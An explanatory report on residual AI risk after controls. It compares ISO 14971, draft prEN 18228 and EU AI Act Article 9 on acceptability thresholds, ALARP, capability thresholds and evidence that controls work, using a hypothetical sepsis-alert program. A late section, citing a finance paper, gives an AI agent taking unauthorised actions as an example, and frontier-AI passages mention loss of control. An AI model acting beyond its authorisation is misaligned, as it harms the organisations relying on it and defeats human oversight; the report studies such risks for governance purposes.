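# Residual risk after controls on AI systems: judging it against a threshold and re-verifying earlier controls

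## What residual risk is and how a risk process reaches it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the people responsible for a system have applied controls to it. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, from retraining a model to having a person check its output. Controls seldom eliminate a risk, so somebody has to estimate what remains and decide whether it is low enough to accept. Manufacturers of medical devices have had an international standard for this work since 2000, and the European Union's AI Act requires similar work for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

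A hypothetical hospital uses a program to detect sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill if treatment comes late. The program reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and alerts a nurse when they look suspicious. Of the 10,000 patients who come in each year, 200 develop sepsis, and the first version of the program misses 40 of them. Its developer retrains it on data from more hospitals, which cuts the misses to 20. The hospital also has a nurse examine every patient every four hours, whatever the program shows, and the nurses find 15 of those 20 in time. The other five are still treated too late. If one in five such delays causes lasting organ damage or death, the hospital should expect about one seriously harmed patient a year.

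The missing alert is a hazard, which means a potential source of harm. In the standards, a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. Here, it is a patient with sepsis going untreated because no alert appeared. The harm is the organ damage or death that can follow. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The retraining and the nurses' rounds are controls, and the residual risk from this hazard is one serious harm per 10,000 admissions. The program has other hazards, such as false alerts, which can put patients on antibiotics they don't need. The overall residual risk is all the residual risks taken together.

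This vocabulary comes from two documents. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, covers risk management for medical devices, including software. iTeh's *AI Risk Management* is the public sample of prEN 18228, a May 2026 draft European standard for AI systems in any sector. Both define residual risk the same way and use "risk control measure" for what this report calls a control.

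ISO 14971 and prEN 18228 define harm differently. In ISO 14971, harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. prEN 18228 adds interference with fundamental rights, and includes damage to property or the environment only where it can affect people's health or rights. Interference requires no injury, so if an outsider reads a patient's records in the sepsis program without consent, that is harm under the draft, even if nothing comes of it and the patient never finds out. It is hard to see what scale could compare such a breach with organ damage, and the draft's definition of severity expressly does not imply a numerical measure.

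### From the first hazard to the overall judgement

*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) describes the ISO 14971 process step by step from the manufacturer's side. The manufacturer begins by writing down what the device is for, which patients it is meant for, who will use it, and how people will predictably misuse it. For example, a sepsis program for adult wards may well end up running on a children's ward, and the manufacturer should consider this before listing hazards.

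The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, both when the device works normally and when something is broken. An error in the model leaves one patient without an alert, while a failed laboratory feed can stop alerts for a whole ward. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and one situation can lead to harms of differing severity. Van Vroonhoven wants manufacturers to assess these as separate risks.

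Estimating a risk means putting values, in numbers or in words, on probability and severity. The probability of harm, P, can be split in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. For the sepsis program with both controls in place, P1 is 5 in 10,000 and P2 is 1 in 5, so the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000. The split is optional. It is useful because P1 and P2 call for different evidence. The developer and the hospital can count how often a patient with sepsis goes unnoticed, but they need clinical data to know what a delay does to the patient. Van Vroonhoven also warns against estimating only the worst case. A false alert does less damage than a missed one, but it can be the larger risk if it happens often enough.

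The manufacturer next compares each estimate with the acceptability criteria it wrote into its plan beforehand. If the risk is acceptable, the estimate becomes the residual risk, with no control added. If it isn't, the manufacturer has to control it, using these options in order of preference: designing the hazard out, adding protective measures such as guards and alarms, and giving users information, including warnings and training. An alarm that sounds when the laboratory feed fails is a protective measure. The four-hourly rounds are a weaker control than they may seem to the developer, because the developer can only ask for them in the instructions and train people to do them.

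Verifying a control takes evidence that it is in place and evidence that it works, and the second is easy to forget. A signed rota is decent evidence that nurses made their rounds, but no evidence that they recognised sepsis in the patients the program had missed. The drop from 20 to five in the example depends entirely on their recognising it.

After verifying the controls, the manufacturer estimates the risk again and compares it with the same criteria, repeating the process as often as necessary. It also has to check that every hazardous situation has been addressed and that the controls have not created new risks or affected existing ones. For example, a model retrained to miss fewer cases may also raise more false alerts.

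After every individual risk has passed, the last step is to judge the risks as a whole. Van Vroonhoven gives two reasons for this step. Several small risks can add up to a large one, and a single control may be reducing two independent risks at once. For example, the nurse who catches missed cases may also stop needless antibiotics after a false alert. If that nurse is absent one night, both risks rise together, and neither of the separate estimates would show it.

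### The two standards side by side

The full standards are for sale. DIN, the German standards body, lists its edition of the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), from €173.40. The tables of contents are public and are enough to show that the order is the same.

| Step | ISO 14971:2019 | prEN 18228:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Estimate each risk | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Compare with the criteria | 6 | 7 |
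| Test the system | no clause of its own | 8 |
| Choose controls | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Put controls in place and verify them | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Evaluate the residual risk | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Weigh benefit against risk | 7.4 | no heading of its own |
| Check for risks from the controls | 7.5 | no heading of its own |
| Check completeness | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Judge the overall residual risk | 8 | 10 |
| Review the process | 9 | 11 |
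| Collect and act on information from use | 10 | 12 |

The likeness is deliberate, as the drafters built on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management", according to the introduction in the iTeh sample. The most visible addition is the clause on testing, which has headings for a test plan, testing in real-world conditions and test reports.

The two missing headings are harder to interpret, because a requirement can sit under another title. Van Vroonhoven discusses the side effects of controls as part of completeness, which does have a heading in the draft. The contents list therefore shows that the drafters gave the check less prominence than their colleagues in medical devices did, but not that they dropped it. Giving it less prominence seems an odd choice for AI systems, where retraining can alter many behaviours at once.

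Medical AI can use the same ISO 14971 risk process as other medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a final draft of guidance on machine learning, confirms that the process applies to devices that use machine learning and adds no requirements. The guidance does not cover devices built on large language models or other generative AI, so their makers can still use ISO 14971 but lack ISO's advice on applying it to machine learning.

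### What the AI Act requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, the parties that develop them and put them on the market, to run a risk management system throughout each system's life. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must identify and analyse risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, take in data from actual use, and adopt measures. Paragraph 5 requires these measures to be such that the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard", and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable".

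These are two tests, and a system can pass one and fail the other. The sepsis program could have a small total risk but fail because of one hazard that nobody has dealt with, or its risk from each hazard could be acceptable while the total is too high. The paragraph doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. According to the introduction to prEN 18228, the provider does this and also sets the criteria, because neither that draft nor ISO 14971 specifies an acceptable level of risk.

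Paragraph 5 also contains an order of preference much like the one for medical devices. The provider first reduces risk through design, then mitigates what design cannot eliminate, then gives information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the parties that use the system in their work. The duty to reduce risk through design applies "in as far as technically feasible". On a plain reading, it does not end once the risk becomes acceptable, so a provider that meets its own threshold may still have design work to do.

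Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. That wording does not easily cover a hospital's decision to halve its night staff, though the decision could endanger patients just as a worse model would.

None of this binds providers yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation delayed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and that the later of the two new dates is August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The German public enquiry on the draft standard closed on 11 November 2026, and iTeh lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's publication date, which would leave providers of standalone systems about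 eight months before their deadline. Following the standard will give them a legal presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal of the EU publishes a reference to it.

### Risk before controls and risk after them

Many risk forms have separate columns for the risk before and after controls. The first version of the sepsis program, without nurses' rounds, would leave 40 patients a year unnoticed, and eight of them would be seriously harmed. With both controls, one patient a year would be seriously harmed. The difference of seven is not necessarily what the controls achieved.

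When a control is always part of the design, Van Vroonhoven considers it enough to estimate the risk with the control in place, and he discourages manufacturers from estimating a theoretical risk without it. Retraining is such a control. The developer sells only the retrained program, so the figure of eight harmed patients applies to a product that no hospital will use. Estimating the risk without controls also lets a developer make almost any set of controls look impressive by choosing a poor enough starting point.

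The advice doesn't apply to controls that can lapse. If the rounds stop, the retrained program leaves 20 patients a year unnoticed, and the expected harm rises from one patient a year to four. The rounds could stop on any short-staffed night, so the hospital should know the expected harm without them. "Before" is also relative, because the residual risk that one control leaves is the starting point for the next. A figure in either column means little unless whoever enters it also lists the controls in force at the time.

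### Two meanings of "risk"

So far risk has meant the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO has another widely used definition. ISO 31000, its general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, from the EU's rail agency, reproduces this definition along with notes that define an effect as a deviation from what was expected, which can be positive, negative or both. ISO 31000 deals with risk that organisations face. ISO presents it as applicable to any activity in any sector, and is now revising it.

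Each definition suits its own purpose. ISO 14971 excludes business risk management from its scope, and prEN 18228 does not cover risk faced by organisations either, though it has an annex on ISO 31000. The general AI standards, however, use the definition based on objectives. ISO's machine-learning draft notes that this definition, used in ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, differs from the one used in healthcare. A team building medical AI can therefore find two meanings of "risk" in two ISO documents. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote shortly after the Act's adoption, makes the same complaint more broadly, saying that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is about risks to individuals.

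This causes problems in the risk register, the table where an organisation lists each risk with its score, owner and controls. If the hospital's register lists "program misses sepsis" as a risk, a clinical safety officer will score it by the effect on patients, while a finance manager may score it by the effect on the hospital through claims, lost reputation and missed targets, and both will be correct by the definitions they know.

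Now suppose the hospital buys insurance against claims. The finance manager correctly lowers the score after controls, because the hospital's financial exposure has fallen, but the expected number of seriously harmed patients is still one a year. Someone who reads the row as a safety entry will think patients are safer, when the insurance has only moved the cost of claims to the insurer. Nurses' rounds can produce the opposite error. They protect patients but strain the budget, so a register that scores effects on the hospital's objectives may show them as only partly beneficial.

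Benefits add to the confusion. If the program shortens hospital stays, ISO 31000 can treat that as a positive effect on an objective and include it in the same assessment as the missed cases. ISO 14971 defines benefit separately and gives benefit-risk analysis its own clause, so somebody has to decide openly whether the benefit justifies the harm. In a single combined score, saved bed-days can offset injured patients without anybody having made that decision. These errors follow from the definitions, which don't show how often real registers contain them. A register can hold both kinds of risk if every row states who bears the loss and each kind has its own scale. An acceptability threshold for harm to patients then applies only to the rows about patients.

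## Setting the acceptability threshold before testing

An acceptability threshold is the level of residual risk, set before testing, above which nobody may simply accept the risk. The sepsis program leaves one patient in 10,000 seriously harmed, but the hospital can't decide whether to use the program from that figure alone. Before the test results arrive, someone has to decide how much harm is too much.

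### Who decides

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to individual companies, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

Makers of medical devices and AI systems mostly set their own thresholds, since neither ISO 14971 nor prEN 18228 specifies an acceptable level of risk. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer's top management to write a policy for establishing the criteria. prEN 18228 takes a similar approach. It has separate clauses for individual risks and overall residual risk, and an annex on the evidence behind the criteria. iTeh's sample shows that the criteria must be objective, but two companies selling near-identical sepsis programs could still choose limits of one and five harmed patients per 10,000.

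Leaving the level open is reasonable, since no single number could suit both a sepsis program and a program that grades exams. But it also lets the company selling the product choose how much harm the product may cause. One outside check is that the draft requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", defined as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice. This helps somewhat with sepsis alerts, which hospitals have used for years, but much less with a kind of system nobody has sold before.

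The draft, prEN 18228, may well become a standard without gaining any numerical limits. Its enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the draft as still under development. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that publish them, adopted an exceptional procedure. A draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the drafters deal with comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, anyone who asked for numerical limits during the enquiry will have to wait for the second edition. The Commission will review each published standard before giving it legal effect (European Commission, *General FAQ*). On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*,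 2026).

The AI Act has two deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The December 2027 deadline covers standalone systems, such as those used in hiring, and the 2 August 2028 deadline covers AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices are such products, so the 2028 deadline would cover the sepsis program if it counts as a high-risk medical device. For machinery, Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Commission will instead write the Act's requirements into the machinery regulation through a delegated act, due by 2 August 2028.

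### What a threshold looks like

The 2018 guidance to DCB0129, the NHS clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health software in England, sets its threshold with a matrix. The matrix has five levels of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood, from very low to very high. Each of the 25 cells has a score from 1 to 5. A manufacturer can accept a 1 without further action, and a 2 if reducing the risk further is impractical or would cost more than it is worth. A 3 is undesirable, and the manufacturer can accept it only if further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

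A matrix is quick to use and easy to explain to clinicians, but the right probability label depends on whether it describes one patient or the whole hospital. For one patient, the probability of serious harm from a missed alert is 1 in 10,000, which most people would call very low. For a hospital with 10,000 such patients a year, the annual chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%, which sounds high. The same risk can fall into two cells with different scores, so the plan has to specify the unit, such as one patient or one hospital over a year, along with the cell. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that risk scores in general can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

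A threshold can also be a maximum rate. The FAA's limit is one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Ziosi and colleagues trace this figure to a 1988 document. They also cite 2020 figures from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The aviation and nuclear limits can't be compared directly, because the first counts a type of failure per hour and the second counts deaths per year.

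For the sepsis program, the hospital and the developer might agree on a maximum of two serious harms per 10,000 admissions. This limit is a rate, so a hospital with twice as many admissions could have twice as many serious harms and still meet it.

A threshold can also be a comparison. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

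Comparisons are appealing because they avoid the question of how many injuries are tolerable in the abstract, but they need a measured baseline. The hospital would have to count how many sepsis cases its nurses recognise in time before it installs the program, because afterwards the nurses will be working with alerts. It can't work out the baseline from the fact that nurses now catch 15 of the 20 cases the program misses, because those cases were hard for the program to detect and the nurses may do better or worse with the rest.

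The last form, a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), has no number. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the benefit. It often works alongside a maximum rate, above which no risk can be justified, and a lower limit, below which nobody has to do more. The duty applies between these limits, which differ by a factor of 100 in the nuclear example. European medical device law has a stricter-sounding duty to reduce risk "as far as possible", and the difference between the two phrases has caused a long dispute.

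### Why the order matters

Suppose the developer tests the sepsis program on 200 patients with sepsis and it detects 176 of them, or 88%. If the plan requires 90%, the program has failed and the developer has more work to do. If the plan sets no threshold, the developer may see the 88% and find good reasons, perhaps even honest ones, why 85% is enough. But if the program had scored 80%, somebody could have found reasons for 75%. Passing such a test gives the hospital no grounds for confidence, because the program could not have failed it.

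In its draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices, ISO (2026) tells manufacturers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the concept stage rather than at the end of development. Otherwise, the test results could influence what counts as a pass. The vote on the draft closed on 21 May 2026.

Moving the threshold after testing is the crudest way to get a pass, but a developer can also choose the measure after seeing the results. If an inadequate program has a 1 in 20 chance of passing on any one measure by luck, and the developer tries five independent measures, the chance that it passes at least one is about 23%. Measures taken on the same patients overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower, but still well above 1 in 20. Leaving out a group of patients on whom the program does badly also makes a pass more likely. Before testing, the plan therefore has to set the threshold,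 the measure, the patients, the size of the test and what happens if the program fails.

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The wording in the 2021 proposal was "preliminarily defined", which a provider could have read as "provisional". Article 9(5) requires residual risk to be acceptable, but the Act doesn't specify when providers must decide what acceptable means. Providers have to look to ISO 14971 or the draft standard for the timing.

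### A good model can still leave too much risk

ISO's guidance distinguishes the acceptance criteria for a device from the criteria for risk acceptability. They need to be separate because only the latter concern patients. For the sepsis program, "detects at least 90% of sepsis cases in the test data" is an acceptance criterion, a measure of the program itself, and "no more than two serious harms per 10,000 admissions" is a criterion for risk acceptability.

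The retrained program meets both the risk limit and the acceptance criterion. If the nurses found only five of the 20 cases it misses, instead of 15, then 15 patients would go untreated and three of them would come to serious harm. The risk would be over the limit, even though the program would still detect 90% of cases. Conversely, a program that detects 85% of cases fails the acceptance criterion, but if the nurses find 25 of the 30 cases it misses, the harm is again one patient a year and the risk is acceptable.

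It makes sense to work out the required detection rate from the acceptable risk. A limit of two serious harms a year allows 10 untreated patients, since one in five such delays causes serious harm. If the nurses find three-quarters of the cases that the program misses, the program may miss 40, so a detection rate of 80% would be just enough. At 90%, the limit holds even if the nurses find only half. The extra 10 percentage points allow for tired or absent nurses. A developer that picks 90% because it sounds good enough may get the same number without knowing how much it depends on the nurses.

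Thresholds sometimes have to change. New clinical evidence might show, for example, that late treatment does more damage than doctors had thought. prEN 18228 has a clause on "establishing and updating" the criteria for residual risk. Such an update is legitimate when the provider records the reason and the date and applies the new threshold to the next test. Relaxing a threshold for a version that has just failed deserves suspicion, because the provider might not have made the same change if the program had passed.

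### How much reduction is enough?

The final wording of the EU AI Act does not settle how much further a provider must reduce a risk that already meets its threshold, a question that was in dispute during the negotiations.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable, citing mainly the history of the same phrase in medical device regulation. ISO 14971 had treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows manufacturers to consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and ISO, working with the Commission, then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations.

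The organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep economic calculations in "a separate document". Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict rule encouraged companies to hide economic calculations they were going to make anyway. This is fairly persuasive evidence of confusion and some bad advice, but it doesn't show that devices became less safe or how many manufacturers took the advice.

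Medical device law has since defined "as far as possible" less strictly, so that manufacturers must reduce risk only as far as they can without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. An electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, would be safer at a power too low to cut, but the law doesn't require that. The AI Act proposal copied much of the medical device wording but omitted this definition.

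Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, borrowed partly from the law of negligence. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care considers how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much less useful they would make the activity. For example, nobody requires drivers to travel at five kilometres an hour, even though it would save many lives. An expensive precaution can also make a useful product unaffordable for people who would have benefited from it.

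The effect of each rule is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the sepsis developer has three further design measures available, with these invented costs and effects:

| Measure | Cost per year | Serious harms prevented per year | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate alert settings for each ward | €50,000 | 0.5 | €100,000 |
| A second model, trained separately | €300,000 | 0.2 | €1.5 million |
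| Continuous readings from every bed | €2 million | 0.1 | €20 million |

Suppose also that the health service is willing to pay €1 million to prevent one serious harm. A plain comparison of costs and benefits would require only the first measure. ALARP requires more, because a company may normally omit only measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly disproportionate" means costing more than three times the benefit, the developer must also adopt the second measure. Taken literally, "as far as possible" requires all three, plus any other measure that would reduce the risk further.

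Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, since it favours safety without ignoring cost. Under ALARP, a control can be left out only if its cost exceeds its benefit by some multiple. They also note that some practitioners raise this multiple as the risk grows, which would suit AI systems that have a small chance of causing very great harm.

The third row of the table understates the case for the stricter rule. The provider pays for a precaution but the patient suffers if it is missing, so a provider that may weigh cost against harm has an interest in overestimating the cost. The provider also holds the cost figures, which an outsider can't easily check. Technical feasibility is easier to check, for example by finding out whether a competitor has already taken the same measure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that a strict rule sends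 a useful signal to companies tempted to save money, and that engineers are poorly placed to decide what a patient's safety is worth before a product has been used.

They reply that risk reduction has to stop somewhere, and that under the strict rule it stops at the state of the art, which often means whatever large companies are doing. They give the example of Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, for what they describe as purely commercial reasons. So even under a rule that formally ignores cost, cost can influence the stopping point through industry practice, and nobody has to defend the calculation.

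The final Act adopted part of what the European Parliament had proposed:

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament amendments, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| The remaining risk must be | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
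| Weigh measures against the system's benefits | no mention | included | no mention |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders | no mention | "when relevant" | no mention |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "as far as technically feasible" would be workable only if people read it together with the Parliament's other references to reasonableness. Several of those are missing from the final text of Article 9. The article still requires measures to be "appropriate and targeted" and the provider to strike "an appropriate balance" in implementing them, and it covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce. A provider could use those words to argue against putting continuous monitoring on every bed, but it would find it much harder to argue against the second model. A sensible provider will write down why it rejected each feasible measure, including the cost if cost was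 the reason.

### Fundamental rights

Both sides of this dispute assume that the harm can be rated on a scale, but the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, many of which have no agreed scale. Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to estimate clearly, even qualitatively. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for them, while others doubt that such harms can be expressed in terms of risk management at all.

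The law treats rights differently from injuries. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the ban on torture and degrading treatment allows no exceptions. Authorities can limit other rights, such as privacy, if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Neither rule sets an acceptable rate of violations. An employer can't defend a hiring program that unlawfully rejects older applicants by showing that it does so only twice in 10,000 applications, or that it saves the company a lot of time.

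Numbers are still useful for finding a problem. Suppose that 150 of the hospital's 200 sepsis patients belong to an ethnic majority and 50 to a minority, and that the program misses 12 in the first group and eight in the second. The overall miss rate is 10%, so the program passes its acceptance criterion. But it misses 8% of cases in the majority and 16% in the minority. A separate criterion for each group would reveal this difference, provided the developer set it before looking at the results. Someone would then have to investigate if the program failed either criterion, though passing both wouldn't prove that it treats people lawfully.

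prEN 18228 has an annex on rights, with about three pages on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, which means it contains guidance and no requirements. There is also the matter of who writes such guidance. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that standards bodies consist mainly of technology industry insiders with little experience of human rights, and that civil society groups often lack the money and standing to take part. They want regulators to give guidance on acceptable risk and affected groups to have a say in it. That would give the choices more legitimacy.

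### Accepted and acceptable

Even a threshold that everyone involved accepts can be wrong. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ethicist Behnam Taebi to distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability. An organisation, a market or a majority of the public may accept a technology because the people at risk lack information or have no realistic alternative. Patients on a ward, for example, seldom know that a sepsis program is monitoring their readings, and few could go to another hospital if they did, so their acceptance is not evidence that the risk is justified.

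Van Lier and colleagues consider a residual risk acceptable when there are credible limits to the harm, someone can justify the risk publicly, and the assessment remains open to change. They write about autonomous robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, but their conditions would suit most AI systems. The first condition covers probability and severity, as well as how many people the risk affects, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone can undo the damage. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are small and easy to repair, but a catastrophic risk isn't acceptable just because it is unlikely.

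The second condition depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. The minority patients in the example bear more risk than the others, and neither the developer nor the hospital manager who accepted the overall rate bears any. These conditions are useful for checking a threshold, but they don't determine what it should be. Two people could apply them carefully to the sepsis program and still disagree about whether the limit should be one harmed patient or two.

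### Capability thresholds in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually set a different kind of threshold, called a capability threshold, which triggers specific safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a developer might require stronger security for any model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues describe such thresholds as a proxy for risk because they don't include the probability or severity of harm.

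A model's risk can change while its capabilities stay the same. A model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if the developer runs it on its own servers and watches for misuse. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and what other obstacles they face. In ISO's terms, a capability threshold is closer to an acceptance criterion for a model than to a criterion for risk acceptability. The sepsis developer had both kinds of criteria and could derive one from the other. Without an explicit limit on harm, it is hard to tell whether a capability threshold is too strict or too lenient.

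Developers can reasonably defend capability thresholds on the grounds that they can test a model's abilities before release, whereas some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no accident record from which to calculate a rate. A capability threshold published in advance is also harder to change unnoticed than a vague promise to be careful. Ziosi and colleagues cite work that would tie these thresholds more closely to harm through detailed scenarios and numerical risk tiers.

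Companies apply risk thresholds in different ways. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed, crossing one of Meta's thresholds leads to outcomes such as stopping development or not releasing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI instead used a series of thresholds, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out.

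Many developers also judge marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. The idea resembles GAMAB, but developers choose their own baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline is always the latest model, risk can climb without any release failing. For example, if a developer allows each new model to be 5% riskier than the one before, risk can rise by 63% over ten releases. A fixed upper limit would stop the climb, but the developer would need an estimate of the risk itself to apply one.

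## Estimating the risk that remains once controls are in place

Comparing a system with a fixed limit requires an estimate of its residual risk. That estimate depends heavily on how much each control is assumed to reduce the risk. If the hospital counts both the retraining and the nurses' rounds, it expects one serious harm from missed sepsis per 10,000 admissions, which is within the agreed limit of two. Without counting the rounds, it expects four, so whether the program passes depends on how good the evidence for the rounds is.

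### When a control earns credit

The estimate should not count a control until there is evidence that it is in place and that it works. MatrixOne's *ISO 14971 risk management for medical devices*, a vendor's guide, tells manufacturers to estimate each risk without any controls they have not yet verified. According to the guide, one of the most common errors auditors find is a severity score that someone has lowered because they expect a control to work. A vendor's guide is weak evidence of what auditors find, but the rule fits the order of steps in ISO 14971.

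The rule also covers controls operated by others. The consultancy 8fold Governance explains that if a manufacturer's instructions rely on the customer's backup power, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that this control is effective. By the same reasoning, the sepsis developer can't count the nurses' rounds as reducing risk merely because it asked for them. It needs figures from hospitals on how many of the missed patients the nurses recognise.

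*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes four levels of evidence for a control. R-BED, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, is a method for using test results to make decisions about deploying an AI system. A control is "present" if it exists and someone has recorded it. It is "designed" once a reviewer has checked, for example, that the model cannot bypass it. It is "observed" if it meets a preset effectiveness threshold in tests under realistic failure, and "verified" when an independent party confirms those results. A control that misses its threshold stays at "designed".

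Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, Srivastava gives no credit to a control rated below "observed" and expects a rating of "verified". A signed rota is only enough to rate the nurses' rounds "present". If the ward staff count the patients they catch, the rounds can be rated "observed" but no higher, because the people running the control also measured it.

A badly worded form can unintentionally undermine an estimate of residual risk. NHS organisations and their suppliers record hazards in a log under DCB0129 and its companion DCB0160, which covers the organisations that use the software. NHS England's template for the log uses the terms "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and the guidance describes the latter as measures "currently in place" that will remain after the system goes live.

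Safehand, a company that trains people to apply these standards, objects to that description. If existing controls are the ones currently in place, then additional controls are ones that may or may not arrive later. But the decision to go live depends on the residual risk, which depends on the additional controls, so the hospital could approve the sepsis program today because of rounds that are due to start next month. Once the rounds start, they would also become existing controls and lower the initial risk, when common sense suggests they should lower the residual risk.

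Safehand reports that organisations fill in these columns in very different ways. It treats ordinary features of the clinical environment, such as professional training and common procedures, as existing controls and counts everything else towards the residual risk. This convention gives each control a fixed column, but it doesn't show that any of the controls work. Training and routine procedures need evidence as much as new software does.

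The criticism of the wording seems fair, but it is reasonable to forecast the effect of planned controls in a hazard log, since the hospital has to choose among them. The forecast does damage only if the hospital relies on it when deciding to go live. Separate columns for planned and verified controls would prevent that. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says the 2018 versions of both standards are still current and gives AI as one reason for revising them. NHS England has closed its consultation and expects that some changes to guidance and templates could come quickly, so it could fix this wording before it revises the standards.

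### Counting incidents before and after

The simplest estimate of how well a control works compares the number of incidents before and after somebody introduced it:

effectiveness = 1 − (incidents after ÷ incidents before)

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software itself. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), a paper on such agents in finance, gives the example of a human approval process that reduces an agent's unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20. The effectiveness of the process is 1 − 20/100, or 80%, and the residual risk is the remaining 20% of the original risk. By the same formula, the nurses' rounds are 75% effective, because they reduce the number of unnoticed patients from 20 to five.

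The formula needs little data and is easy to check, but it attributes the whole change in incidents to the control, and other things change too. If the agent handled half as many transactions in the second year, there would have been about 50 incidents without any new control, so the true effectiveness is 60%. Dividing incidents by transactions corrects for this. Organisations also often add a control after a bad year, which is harder to correct for. If a typical year has 40 incidents, most of the fall from 100 to 20 would have happened anyway, and the approval process only reduced incidents from 40 to 20.

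The formula also counts only reported incidents. If staff don't report half of them because they assume the approver will, 40 real incidents will be counted as 20. Srivastava therefore treats observed harm as a lower bound on true harm.

Counting incidents also gives each one the same weight. Suppose that 80 of the 100 unauthorised actions cost €100 each and 20 cost €10,000 each. An approver who stops all the small ones and none of the large ones is 80% effective by the formula, but reduces the total loss by only about 4%, from €208,000 to €200,000.

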